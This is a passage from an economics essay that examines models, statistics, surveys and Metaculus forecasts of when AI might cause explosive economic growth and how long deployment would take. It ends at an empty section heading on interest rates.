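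Combining these estimates with national accounts, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the gain from automation came from giving tasks to machines that kept improving. If machines had kept only the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. But the results are fragile. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

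In the forward-looking part of the model, a fixed share of output pays for research. New ideas improve machines much more than people, so machines become the cheaper choice for more and more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In one, AI continues the pattern of machine improvement in American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

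In the March 2026 draft, growth in the first scenario rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. In the second scenario, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. A hyperbola drawn through the growth rates for 2030 and 2040 would pass 30% in about 2051.

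The second scenario begins with growth already above 4% in 2020. Actual growth was far lower, so the scenario's dates have the same fault as Roodman's 2047. Jones and Tonetti present the two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between.

The figures have changed from draft to draft. In January, Jones and Tonetti projected output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060, and warned on the first page that the numbers would change. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, describes explosive growth as possible "but with a 75-year delay." By May the fast scenario had become faster. In Jones's lecture slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 7.3% and then 13.0% where the March draft had 6.1% and 9.6%. If those figures are for the same years, the hyperbola reaches 30% growth in about 2046, five years sooner than in March.

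Whether growth ever explodes in the slow scenario depends on a single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop more than pays for the next, and growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. In the March draft, Φ is 2.06 in the computing scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. With the population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to growth of 19% a year in the very long run. A Φ of 0.97 would lead to 32%, and the January parameters put Φ above 1. Task histories compiled by ChatGPT cannot settle a difference of 0.02, so the model doesn't really establish whether the slow path ends in explosive growth.

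These values of Φ describe an economy in which the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which people always do 3% of tasks. Growth then rises for a long time before falling to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. The equations in the March draft imply that automation could raise output per person to at most about eighteen times its present level. That would be enough for eleven years of growth at 30%, so explosive growth would be possible even if a few tasks always required people, but it could not last.

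In the slow scenario, all three versions look almost the same for the next 75 years, so growth figures from this century would not show which one is true.

The 75-year delay and the wait until 2060 both start from roughly the present, and machines become able to do the remaining tasks during those decades. Jones writes in the abstract of the related essay that growth accelerates only after automation has dealt with the vast majority of weak links. Most of the long delay therefore comes before machines can do everything. Subtracting 75 years from a growth date to estimate when such machines arrive would count the same decades twice.

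### Two objections to the slow path

In March 2026, Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticised the model, particularly its January figure of 4% by 2040. Coey thinks the historical accounting is reasonable but that nothing in the forecast is specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

The model leaves out directed research. It assumes that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, but companies would concentrate on whichever task was holding up the rest. Jones's own slides support Coey on this point, since weak links earn high returns and a company can earn more by automating a task as it becomes scarcer.

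Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. Machines in the model already replace workers one task at a time, so adding digital workers would matter most if AI became able to do many tasks at once. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, because it treats all ideas alike. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, and gives no alternative growth path.

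Karthik Tadepalli has since modelled the AI loop by itself in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The model holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed to test whether AI progress could still keep accelerating. It could, but only if two returns are both above 1, meaning that doubling total research effort more than doubles both the AI labour that the chips supply and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the first return and 3.45 for the second, both with wide ranges, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations.

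Weak links therefore limit AI research too, though they don't clearly prevent an explosion there. Such an explosion would bring the capability date forward without adding any factories. Growth might also speed up sooner, but the gap between the capability date and faster growth could widen.

Peter McCluskey argues on the blog Bayesian Investor that automation will finish much sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. The fastest scenario in the draft he read has 13% growth by 2040, and he expects at least 30% by then. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will spend several more decades doing jobs such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a building or caring for a patient with dementia. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

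On this view, the value of σ hardly matters, because it determines how much human bottlenecks limit output, and those bottlenecks will soon be gone. McCluskey expects other weak links to remain, such as energy. He also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before recent advances in AI could have affected them much.

McCluskey's evidence comes mainly from cognitive work, above all the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. He argues that physical work will follow the same pattern, since robots now have learning software comparable to a person's and mainly need more data, more computing and ordinary hardware engineering. He may be right, but software trends are weak evidence about hardware. In his slides, Jones points to the slow progress of self-driving cars. If McCluskey's forecast for robots is off by ten years, his growth date is probably off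 by about as much.

### What cognitive AI could do by 2030

Korinek and colleagues work out what AI would do to the US economy if it spread quickly through office and professional work while physical work stayed as it is. Their model is useful here because it separates what AI can do from how much people use it. AI's effect on productivity depends on the product of three numbers:

share of tasks AI can do × share of that work people give to it × gain on each piece of work

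They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it for a tenth of that work. In their extreme scenario, AI can do 50% of tasks by the start of 2030 and people use it for 60% of that work, so AI performs 30% of all tasks, including almost half of cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity wherever people use it. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15.4% a year. They don't assign this scenario a probability. In their other two scenarios, growth is 2.4% and 5.4%.

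The paper describes the extreme scenario as comparable to those in earlier studies of AGI-driven growth, including Korinek and Suh's and the GATE model. Growth in that scenario still reaches only about half the threshold for explosive growth. The scenarios stop at 2030, mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

In this model, the deployment lag could give two economies with identical AI very different GDP gains. Suppose AI in 2030 is as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people use it for only a fifth of the suitable work, as in the modest scenario. By the paper's approximate formulas, the gain in GDP is then only about a third of that in the extreme scenario.

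In this model, growth also stays high only if AI keeps spreading. If capability and use stopped rising in 2030, GDP would stay higher, but most of the extra growth would end. Faster research would not soon make up for that loss. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because research also depends on physical work and the benefits of extra research take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound, since their model, which by design cannot produce an explosion, leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

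Physical capital limits the gains too. In the extreme scenario, the economy needs 56% more capital than it would have had without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume capital can expand fairly easily, since companies can finance computing equipment around the world and build it in a year or two. If capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain in GDP would fall from 32% to 21%. With unlimited capital at today's rate of return, the gain would be 43%.

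### How fast machines could multiply

In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, full automation with no further improvement would leave growth at about 3% a year, even though machines could do everything, including building more machines, because people would still consume most of the output. The capital stock is worth about two and a half years of output, and the economy invests 20% of its output, so new investment equals 8% of the existing stock each year. Since 5% of the capital wears out each year, the stock grows by 3%.

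Two changes could raise this to 30%. The economy could invest far more, but at today's output per unit of capital it would have to put 80 to 90% of everything it produced into new capital. Alternatively, investment could stay at 20% if output per unit of capital rose about fourfold. A factory complex would then produce its own value in goods in about seven or eight months, compared with thirty months now.

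Research would raise output per machine over time, and Jones and Tonetti's March equations describe how fast. Suppose machines become just good enough to do every task overnight, and that they start with the same output per unit of capital as today. Running the equations forward from there gives the following delays:

| How fast machines improve at first | Years to 30% growth if the economy invests 20% of output | If it invests 40% |
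|---|---|---|
| At the pace of American business since 1950 | About 13 | About 5 |
| At the pace of the computer industry | About 4 | A little over 1 |

Research makes a large difference to the top row. If machines improved only at the historical pace, the thirteen years would become about thirty.

All these delays are shorter than the forty years that electricity took. McCluskey's forecast, with robots around 2030 and explosive growth by 2040, implies a delay of ten years or less, within the table's range. Jones and Tonetti's equations thus broadly support his view of what would happen once machines can do everything, and his main disagreement with them is about when machines will reach that point.

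Real delays could be longer. The equations leave out land, ores and the electricity grid, any of which could become the next bottleneck. They also assume that new factories and power stations start producing at once. Investing 40% of output would probably require very high returns or a government determined to build.

The delay could also be shorter than in the table, because automation is unlikely to happen all at once. If it is gradual, growth is already rising when machines take over the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's computing scenario, the explosion comes at about the time the last weak links disappear, which leaves almost no delay after full automation.

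If investment is 20% of output, the delays are 13 and 4 years. Subtracting them from Davidson's simulated date of 2043 puts full automation between 2030 and 2039, and subtracting them from Davidson's later date of about 2075 puts it between 2062 and 2071. These dates are for machines that can do both physical and cognitive work. AGI could come earlier, by however long it takes for capable robots to follow. Jones and Tonetti's equations can't be used to estimate that interval because they don't distinguish cognitive from physical work.

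## What output statistics show while AI advances

People now use AI for work that only skilled specialists could do a few years ago, so current statistics partly test how long output takes to respond. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An internal OpenAI model has disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). AI also does a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight AI research tasks and found that Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task.

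### Growth in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). It had grown about as fast a year earlier, at 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026, *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*), before slowing to 0.2% in the next quarter. Growth averaged about 2.2% over the four quarters to September 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

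Productivity is a better guide to AI's effect than GDP, because GDP also rises when people work more hours. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and by 2.4% over the whole year. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. So productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but at a normal pace for the post-war period. The current average starts three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can explain only part of it.

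Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year, while in manufacturing it fell by 0.1%. BLS measures output differently in manufacturing, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures would fit an economy in which AI has begun to take over office work but not factory work. They would also fit an ordinary surge in profits, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

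The IMF puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, and ABC News reports that an AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from much higher oil and gas prices. Growth would probably have been higher without the war that disrupted oil shipments, but nothing suggests it would have been near the 7% that Roodman's model gave for 2020.

### How much of this growth comes from AI

Brown attributes part of the strong third quarter to business investment in AI and software, but gives no figure for AI's share of investment or growth. Any such figure has to allow for imports. If an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and other equipment, US GDP rises by only $4 billion. The other $6 billion counts as output in the countries that made the equipment. The IMF estimates that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of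 net import demand for AI-related equipment. The correction is therefore probably large for the United States, but gross world product doesn't need it because imports and exports cancel out worldwide.

The investment boom also isn't the effect that a deployment lag is supposed to measure, because a new data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. According to a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*), the IMF treats AI's effect so far as a boost to demand. It is not yet clear whether AI will also raise supply through higher productivity.

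By a rough calculation, the supply effect may still be small. Korinek, Jones and colleagues estimate in their Anthropic paper that AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, a tenth of the 14% it could do. If AI doubled productivity in that 1.4%, output would be roughly 1% higher than without it. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which would be very hard to see in figures that regularly swing by several points from one quarter to the next.

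Surveys also suggest that AI use is widespread but limited in frequency and in its effect on profits. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but 16% used it daily. The share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

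Even quick adoption of AI may change little at first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that workers took up chatbots rapidly but their earnings and recorded hours barely changed in the first years.

### What the statistics miss

The productivity J-curve, described by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, is one reason official figures might understate AI's effect. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year, and the firm takes ten of them off client work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Measured output drops to $9 million, although the ten have produced something of lasting value. Two years later all 100 are back on client work and output reaches $12 million. Measured output fell by 10% and then rose by 33%, while true output stayed at about $10 million and then rose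 by 20%. Measured growth is therefore too low during the reorganisation and too high afterwards.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labour, would have been 15.9% higher in 2017 if it had included the intangible assets that go with computers and software. Even if the whole gap had built up since 1995, it would add only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth.

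Unmeasured investment, which causes the productivity J-curve, cannot keep a growth explosion out of the output statistics. It distorts measured growth only when it rises or falls, because a constant amount leaves the same gap between actual and measured output every year. For 30% growth to be measured as 3%, firms would have to raise their unmeasured investment by 27% of GDP in a single year.

GDP also misses value from free products. It counts what people pay, so a chatbot that costs nothing adds nothing directly, however useful it is. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell of the research group Epoch AI describes one remedy. Researchers on a project called GDP-B survey people about how much money they would accept to give up a product, and add the answers to output. They estimated that including Facebook would have raised US growth by 0.05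 to 0.11 percentage points a year. AI may well be worth more to its users than Facebook, but if a billion people each got $1,000 a year of uncounted value from AI, the total would be $1 trillion, or about 1% of world output. That value would raise growth only while it was increasing.

Price indexes cause a similar error. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing price rises from the growth of spending, so if they miss an improvement in quality, they count some real growth as inflation. New goods are especially difficult because they had no price the year before. De Long added two doublings to output since 1800 for this reason, which comes to about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

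Revisions are also large for single quarters. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) give the earlier figures for the two most recent quarters.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate of US growth (annual rate) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
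| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Revisions are smaller over longer periods. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a preliminary figure of 2.1% for productivity growth over the latest year, which was later revised to 2.4%. A single quarter is weak evidence, but revisions won't turn a year of ordinary growth into one of explosive growth.

These errors partly overlap, since many free products are also new, and together they might hide a percentage point or two of growth a year. A reader of Davidson's work asked whether uncounted new products could bring recent growth into line with Roodman's hyperbola. Davidson doubted it for two reasons. People wouldn't pay enough for free services such as email and social media to make a huge difference, and statisticians also have trouble measuring growth in the 1700s and 1800s, when new goods such as railways and cotton cloth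 were changing people's lives. Correcting both periods would raise growth in both, but to fit Roodman's model, recent growth would have to rise relative to earlier growth. Just raising the recent world average to the model's 7% would take about 3.5 extra points a year.

### Why measured growth might never reach 30%

Better surveys and price indexes could in principle fix all of these errors. Trammell argues that real GDP also has a problem that better measurement would not fix, and that this problem could become much more serious after full automation.

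Real growth is a weighted average of the growth of every good, in which each good counts in proportion to its share of spending:

growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good makes up 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, real GDP rises by 0.2%. Weighting goods this way measures prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and spends their money in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. But people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer, so the weights change as the economy grows.

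In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People soon have so much food that more of it hardly matters, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. Real growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well. If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall and end up lower than if nobody had invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food in both cases.

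In a more extreme example, every good goes through its own explosion. Trammell compares the goods to books. Anyone can already open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so the supply of old stories is in effect infinite, but people spend their money on new books. In the model, the quantity of each good reaches infinity at a finite date, with later goods reaching it later. By the time a good becomes free, its share of spending has dropped to zero. A good's share of spending multiplied by its growth rate stays the same for as long as people pay for it, so total growth is constant. With Trammell's numbers it is 400% per unit of time, but the unit is arbitrary. If one unit is a century, real GDP grows at a steady 4% a year while the supply of one good after another explodes.

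Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this has kept growth in the richest countries so steady since families became smaller. Growth used to mean mostly more people, which is rather like making more copies of a single good, but since then it has mostly meant new kinds of goods for each person. If that is right, AI could restore the old loop between output and ideas without bringing back hyperbolic growth in GDP.

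This differs from Jones and Tonetti's model, where the weak links are tasks that machines cannot yet do well. In Trammell's examples, machines can do everything, but new goods hold down measured growth. Output of new goods may often grow slowly because researchers have to divide their efforts among more products and companies that learn by producing have had little practice with a new one. But the argument assumes that people lose interest in more of what they already have. If enough buyers always want more computing power or spacecraft, and machines can multiply those quickly, spending on them will remain a large share of the total and measured growth could still explode.

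In a fully automated economy, growth depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, so there is no biological reason to think that the limit is low. But Trammell sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, perhaps natural beaches, historical artefacts or dealings with human beings, permanently holds growth to at most ten times today's rate. In the remaining cases, Trammell gives a one-in-four chance that growth still peaks at or below that level, which brings the total chance of this outcome to about one half.

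By Trammell's odds, there is an even chance that measured growth never gets past about 30%, and in many of the futures where it doesn't, machines can do everything. Those futures would have no growth date from which to subtract to get an AI date. The definition of TAI also becomes less clear, because whether a system "would" raise growth tenfold depends partly on which new goods people choose to buy.

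The economist Anton Korinek raises a different problem in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's report on explosive growth. He points out that GDP counts only final goods, meaning those that people consume or that firms and governments invest in. Most of what an AI system uses, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as an intermediate good and does not add to GDP. By driving up the price of energy, AI might even reduce real GDP as people experience it.

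Korinek imagines humans on one island and AIs on another. The humans sell oil to the AIs, whose technology doubles every year, and buy AI services in return. If these services stayed at 2% of human spending while the amount humans bought doubled every year, they would add only 2 percentage points a year to the human economy's growth. The AIs' own economy would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Korinek calls this kind of take-off, with relative stagnation in the human economy, one of his central scenarios.

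For this to happen, most of the AI economy's growth has to stay outside the human accounts. New server farms count as investment, as Korinek notes, and so would new robots and factories. A take-off that relied on rapid construction in ordinary countries would therefore show up in their GDP, as the data-centre boom already does. The islands represent a later stage, when machines mostly produce for other machines and statisticians no longer count that output in the human economy.

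### What ordinary growth implies about the lag

None of this explains why growth has been ordinary over the past three years. People still consume almost everything the economy produces, and the measurement errors are far too small to hide growth of 30%. US growth has been close to 2% a year, which seems to rule out immediate adoption. By Davidson's formula, automating 14% of tasks should raise output by at least 16%. If AI had gained those abilities over three years and firms had used them at once, they would have added about 5 points to US growth each year.

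This gives a very rough lower limit for the lag. If the share of tasks AI could do rose steadily from almost nothing at the end of 2022 to 14% in mid-2026, it passed 1.4% in the spring of 2023. Actual use had reached 1.4% by mid-2026, about three years later. But three years is close to the longest lag that such a young technology could show, so the data would look much the same whether wide use took five years or forty.

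The deployment lag for transformative AI may not have started, because AI that can do 14% of tasks probably could not cause explosive growth. Even by Davidson's upper guess, full use of such AI would raise output by 57%, which is less than the doubling in Cotra's rule of thumb. The 14% estimate is uncertain, AI has improved since mid-2026, and the leading companies have stronger systems that they haven't released. Still, if no AI available in 2024 or 2025 was transformative, we can't use ordinary growth in those years to estimate how long the economy takes to respond to transformative AI.

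Current growth is stronger evidence about the growth date. Suppose AI now adds half a percentage point to annual world growth, about the most it could add without anyone being sure. For world growth to reach 30%, that contribution has to rise to 27 points, which takes between five and six doublings. If it doubled every year, growth would reach 30% around 2032. An earlier date would require AI's contribution to grow faster or to jump. Reaching 30% in 2043, the median in Davidson's simulations of Roodman's model, would take only one doubling every three years, so AI's contribution would be just one point in 2029.

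## What forecasters and markets imply about the gap

Nobody can yet measure how long the economy takes to respond to transformative AI, but people have forecast when the AI and its economic effects will arrive. When the same people forecast both, the time between their dates can serve as an estimate of the deployment lag, though it can mislead because the two questions may describe the same event or make people think of different futures.

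### Two dates for the same ability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the project AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 researchers who answered a similar question about every occupation gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2116.

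Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so those 69 years should not include the time between invention and use, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too, and the gap between the two dates should be close to zero.

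Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their answers later. Some respondents may also have included adoption despite being told not to, or thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

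Other differences in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone by certain years, and half gave the years by which the probability of reaching it would hit certain levels. For machines that can do every task, the first group put a 50% chance at 34 years away, and the second group put it at 17.

The gap has also changed a lot between surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the original 2016 survey, in which respondents expected full automation of occupations in 122 years, 77 years after machines could do every task. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 in the 2023 survey. Within the 2023 survey, it shrinks to ten years if one compares the years with a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037. A real deployment lag is unlikely to vary this much between surveys or with the probability chosen.

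In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called this the most recent large survey, but some of its forecasts are already out of date. The combined forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics in 27 years, or about 2050. The OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which GeekRadar reported in December 2026, came about 24 years earlier than forecast. When respondents named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work.

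### Growth after rapid AI progress

A better way to learn what people believe about the lag is to describe the AI to them and ask only about its effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed people this way for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average.

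They forecast US growth under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can run a robot in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The instructions said the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or integration problems might delay its use.

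| Group | Overall forecast for annual US growth, 2045–49 | Forecast if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median is close to 30%, even though the machines in the rapid scenario would have existed for at least fourteen years by then. Respondents were supposed to assume that this scenario had happened, so the 14% chance the economists gave it doesn't explain the modest growth figures.

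Extrapolating from the economists' medians, Karger and colleagues put US output in 2050 at $54.7 trillion if progress is rapid, 25% more than in the overall forecast. By Davidson's formula, automating 20% of tasks would be enough for a gain that large. The economists therefore seem to expect that firms will leave much of AI's ability unused for twenty years, or that something else will cancel most of the benefit. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Other reasons included trade wars, ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

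That is a long delay compared with the 4 to 13 years that Jones and Tonetti's equations give between full automation and 30% growth. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, since the equations assume machines can do every task, while the rapid scenario assumes they can do only most tasks. Respondents also forecast growth for just two periods, 2025–29 and 2045–49, so their answers would not show an explosion that began and ended in the 2030s.

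Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement came from different views about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about AI progress. Two people can therefore agree on when such AI will arrive and still give very different growth dates. Converting someone's growth date into an AI date would require knowing the lag they expect between the two.

The institute's regular expert panel is somewhat more optimistic about growth. In June and July 2026, its median forecast if AI progress is rapid was 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median for developing economies was close to 6%. At these medians, world growth would be about twice the current rate rather than ten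 times.

The same panel has dated AGI, but that date already includes part of the lag. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are for when most panel members agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does, and the system has to be commercially available. They also assume that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be around 2057. But the definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the people it could replace, so a system could qualify as AGI years before most firms had a reason to use it.

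### Forecasting the gap itself

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have forecast when AGI and explosive growth will arrive, and some have also forecast the time between them. Anthony (2020) wrote the question on the first general AI system, and Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) covers the first year of 30% growth. The middle half in the table runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined forecast.

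| Forecast | Date of forecast | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | About 1,800 |
| Transformative AI | October 2025 | May 2042 | April 2031 to January 2069 | 163 |
| First year of 30% world growth | October 2025 | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | 114 |
| Years from AGI to the first year of 25% world growth | October 2025 | 3.4 | −1.6 to 13.7 | 65 |
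| World growth five years after AGI | 2026 | 7.4% | 3.4% to 11.6% | 35 |

Subtracting the general AI date from the growth date gives a gap of almost 22 years, but the direct forecast of the gap is 3.4 years. The lower growth threshold explains little of this difference, because growth on Roodman's curve rises from 25% to 30% in only about a year.

Most of the difference could arise even if everyone were consistent. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. In the first, AGI arrives in 2030 and growth never explodes. In the second, AGI arrives in 2035 and growth explodes in 2040. In the third, AGI arrives in 2060 and growth explodes in 2065. The median date is 2035 for AGI but 2065 for the explosion, because a future with no explosion counts as later than any date. The medians are thirty years apart even though the median lag between AGI and the explosion is five years.

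The forecasters aren't entirely consistent, though. If 25% growth usually came within four years of AGI, growth five years after AGI should be well above the 7.4% that Metaculus users forecast. The forecasts of explosive growth conflict too. At the end of 2024, 37 people on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave an 84% chance that no year before 2043 would have 30% growth, which leaves a 16% chance of an explosion by then. Ten months later, forecasts on the question in the table implied a 25% chance by the end of 2035. The groups are small and partly different, and some forecasters may have changed their minds in between.

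The short direct forecast may also come partly from how people understood AGI. In the background text for the question on the gap, a Metaculus user called nostramus first describes AGI as human-level intellectual ability, then suggests that economic impact is a more concrete way to classify AI and quotes Cotra's definition of transformative AI. A forecaster who took AGI to mean software that speeds up growth tenfold would expect a short gap. An earlier version of the forecast, on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), had a median of 4.2 years. In both versions, forecasters put more than a quarter of the probability on growth reaching 25% before AGI.

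Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) avoids most of these problems. In October 2025, its 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance of at least one year of 30% growth within fifteen years of human-level AI. This is probably the most useful Metaculus forecast for converting a growth date into an AI date, because it puts human-level AI before the growth explosion and allows for the possibility that growth never explodes. Its forecasters were also far more optimistic about growth than the economists were.

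The median forecast for general AI moved from June 2033 to November 2030 over the following year. If the growth median stayed at 2055, the gap widened by about two and a half years, even if no one changed their view of how slowly firms adopt AI.

### Barnett's and Erdil's growth dates

On Epoch AI's 2025 podcast, Barnett expected US growth to exceed 5% in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected this to take 30 to 35. Both dates presumably depend on wide use of AGI, so they already include the deployment lag.

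Barnett also gave a median of about 20 years for 30% growth. That leaves five to ten years between the first clear acceleration and explosive growth, whereas on Roodman's curve growth takes about thirty years to rise from 5% to 30%. Barnett was less sure that the explosion would happen, giving a 70 to 80% chance that human-level systems would lead to it.

Erdil has also forecast when AI will fully automate remote work, which is closer to a capability. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it takes ten years or less. (Erdil's growth-mode calculation, which used no evidence about AI, had put the end of the present mode more than a century away.) Subtracting 20 years from 30 to 35 suggests a lag of 10 to 15 years, but the remote-work date is partly economic too.

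This is because Erdil based his estimate on revenue. He put the world's wages for work that people could do from home at about $20 trillion a year, and asked when the AI industry's revenue would reach that amount. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips for AI, would get there in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate. Erdil expected the growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and so arrived at a later date. A system that could do all remote work but had few customers would not meet this test, so the 20 years already include much of the deployment lag.

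Growth might also pass 5% before AI has automated all remote work. By Erdil's figures, people doing such work earn a little over a quarter of US GDP. Davidson's formula implies that automating all of it would raise output by at least 38%. If that gain were spread over ten years, it would add about 3 percentage points to annual growth, enough to push US growth past 5% while the automation was still under way. But Erdil doesn't expect a substantial acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy.

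The two forecasts also come from different occasions. On the podcast, Erdil's date for AI that could do any remote job was around 2055, almost the same as his growth date. With that date, the lag is five years at most.

### What low interest rates rule out

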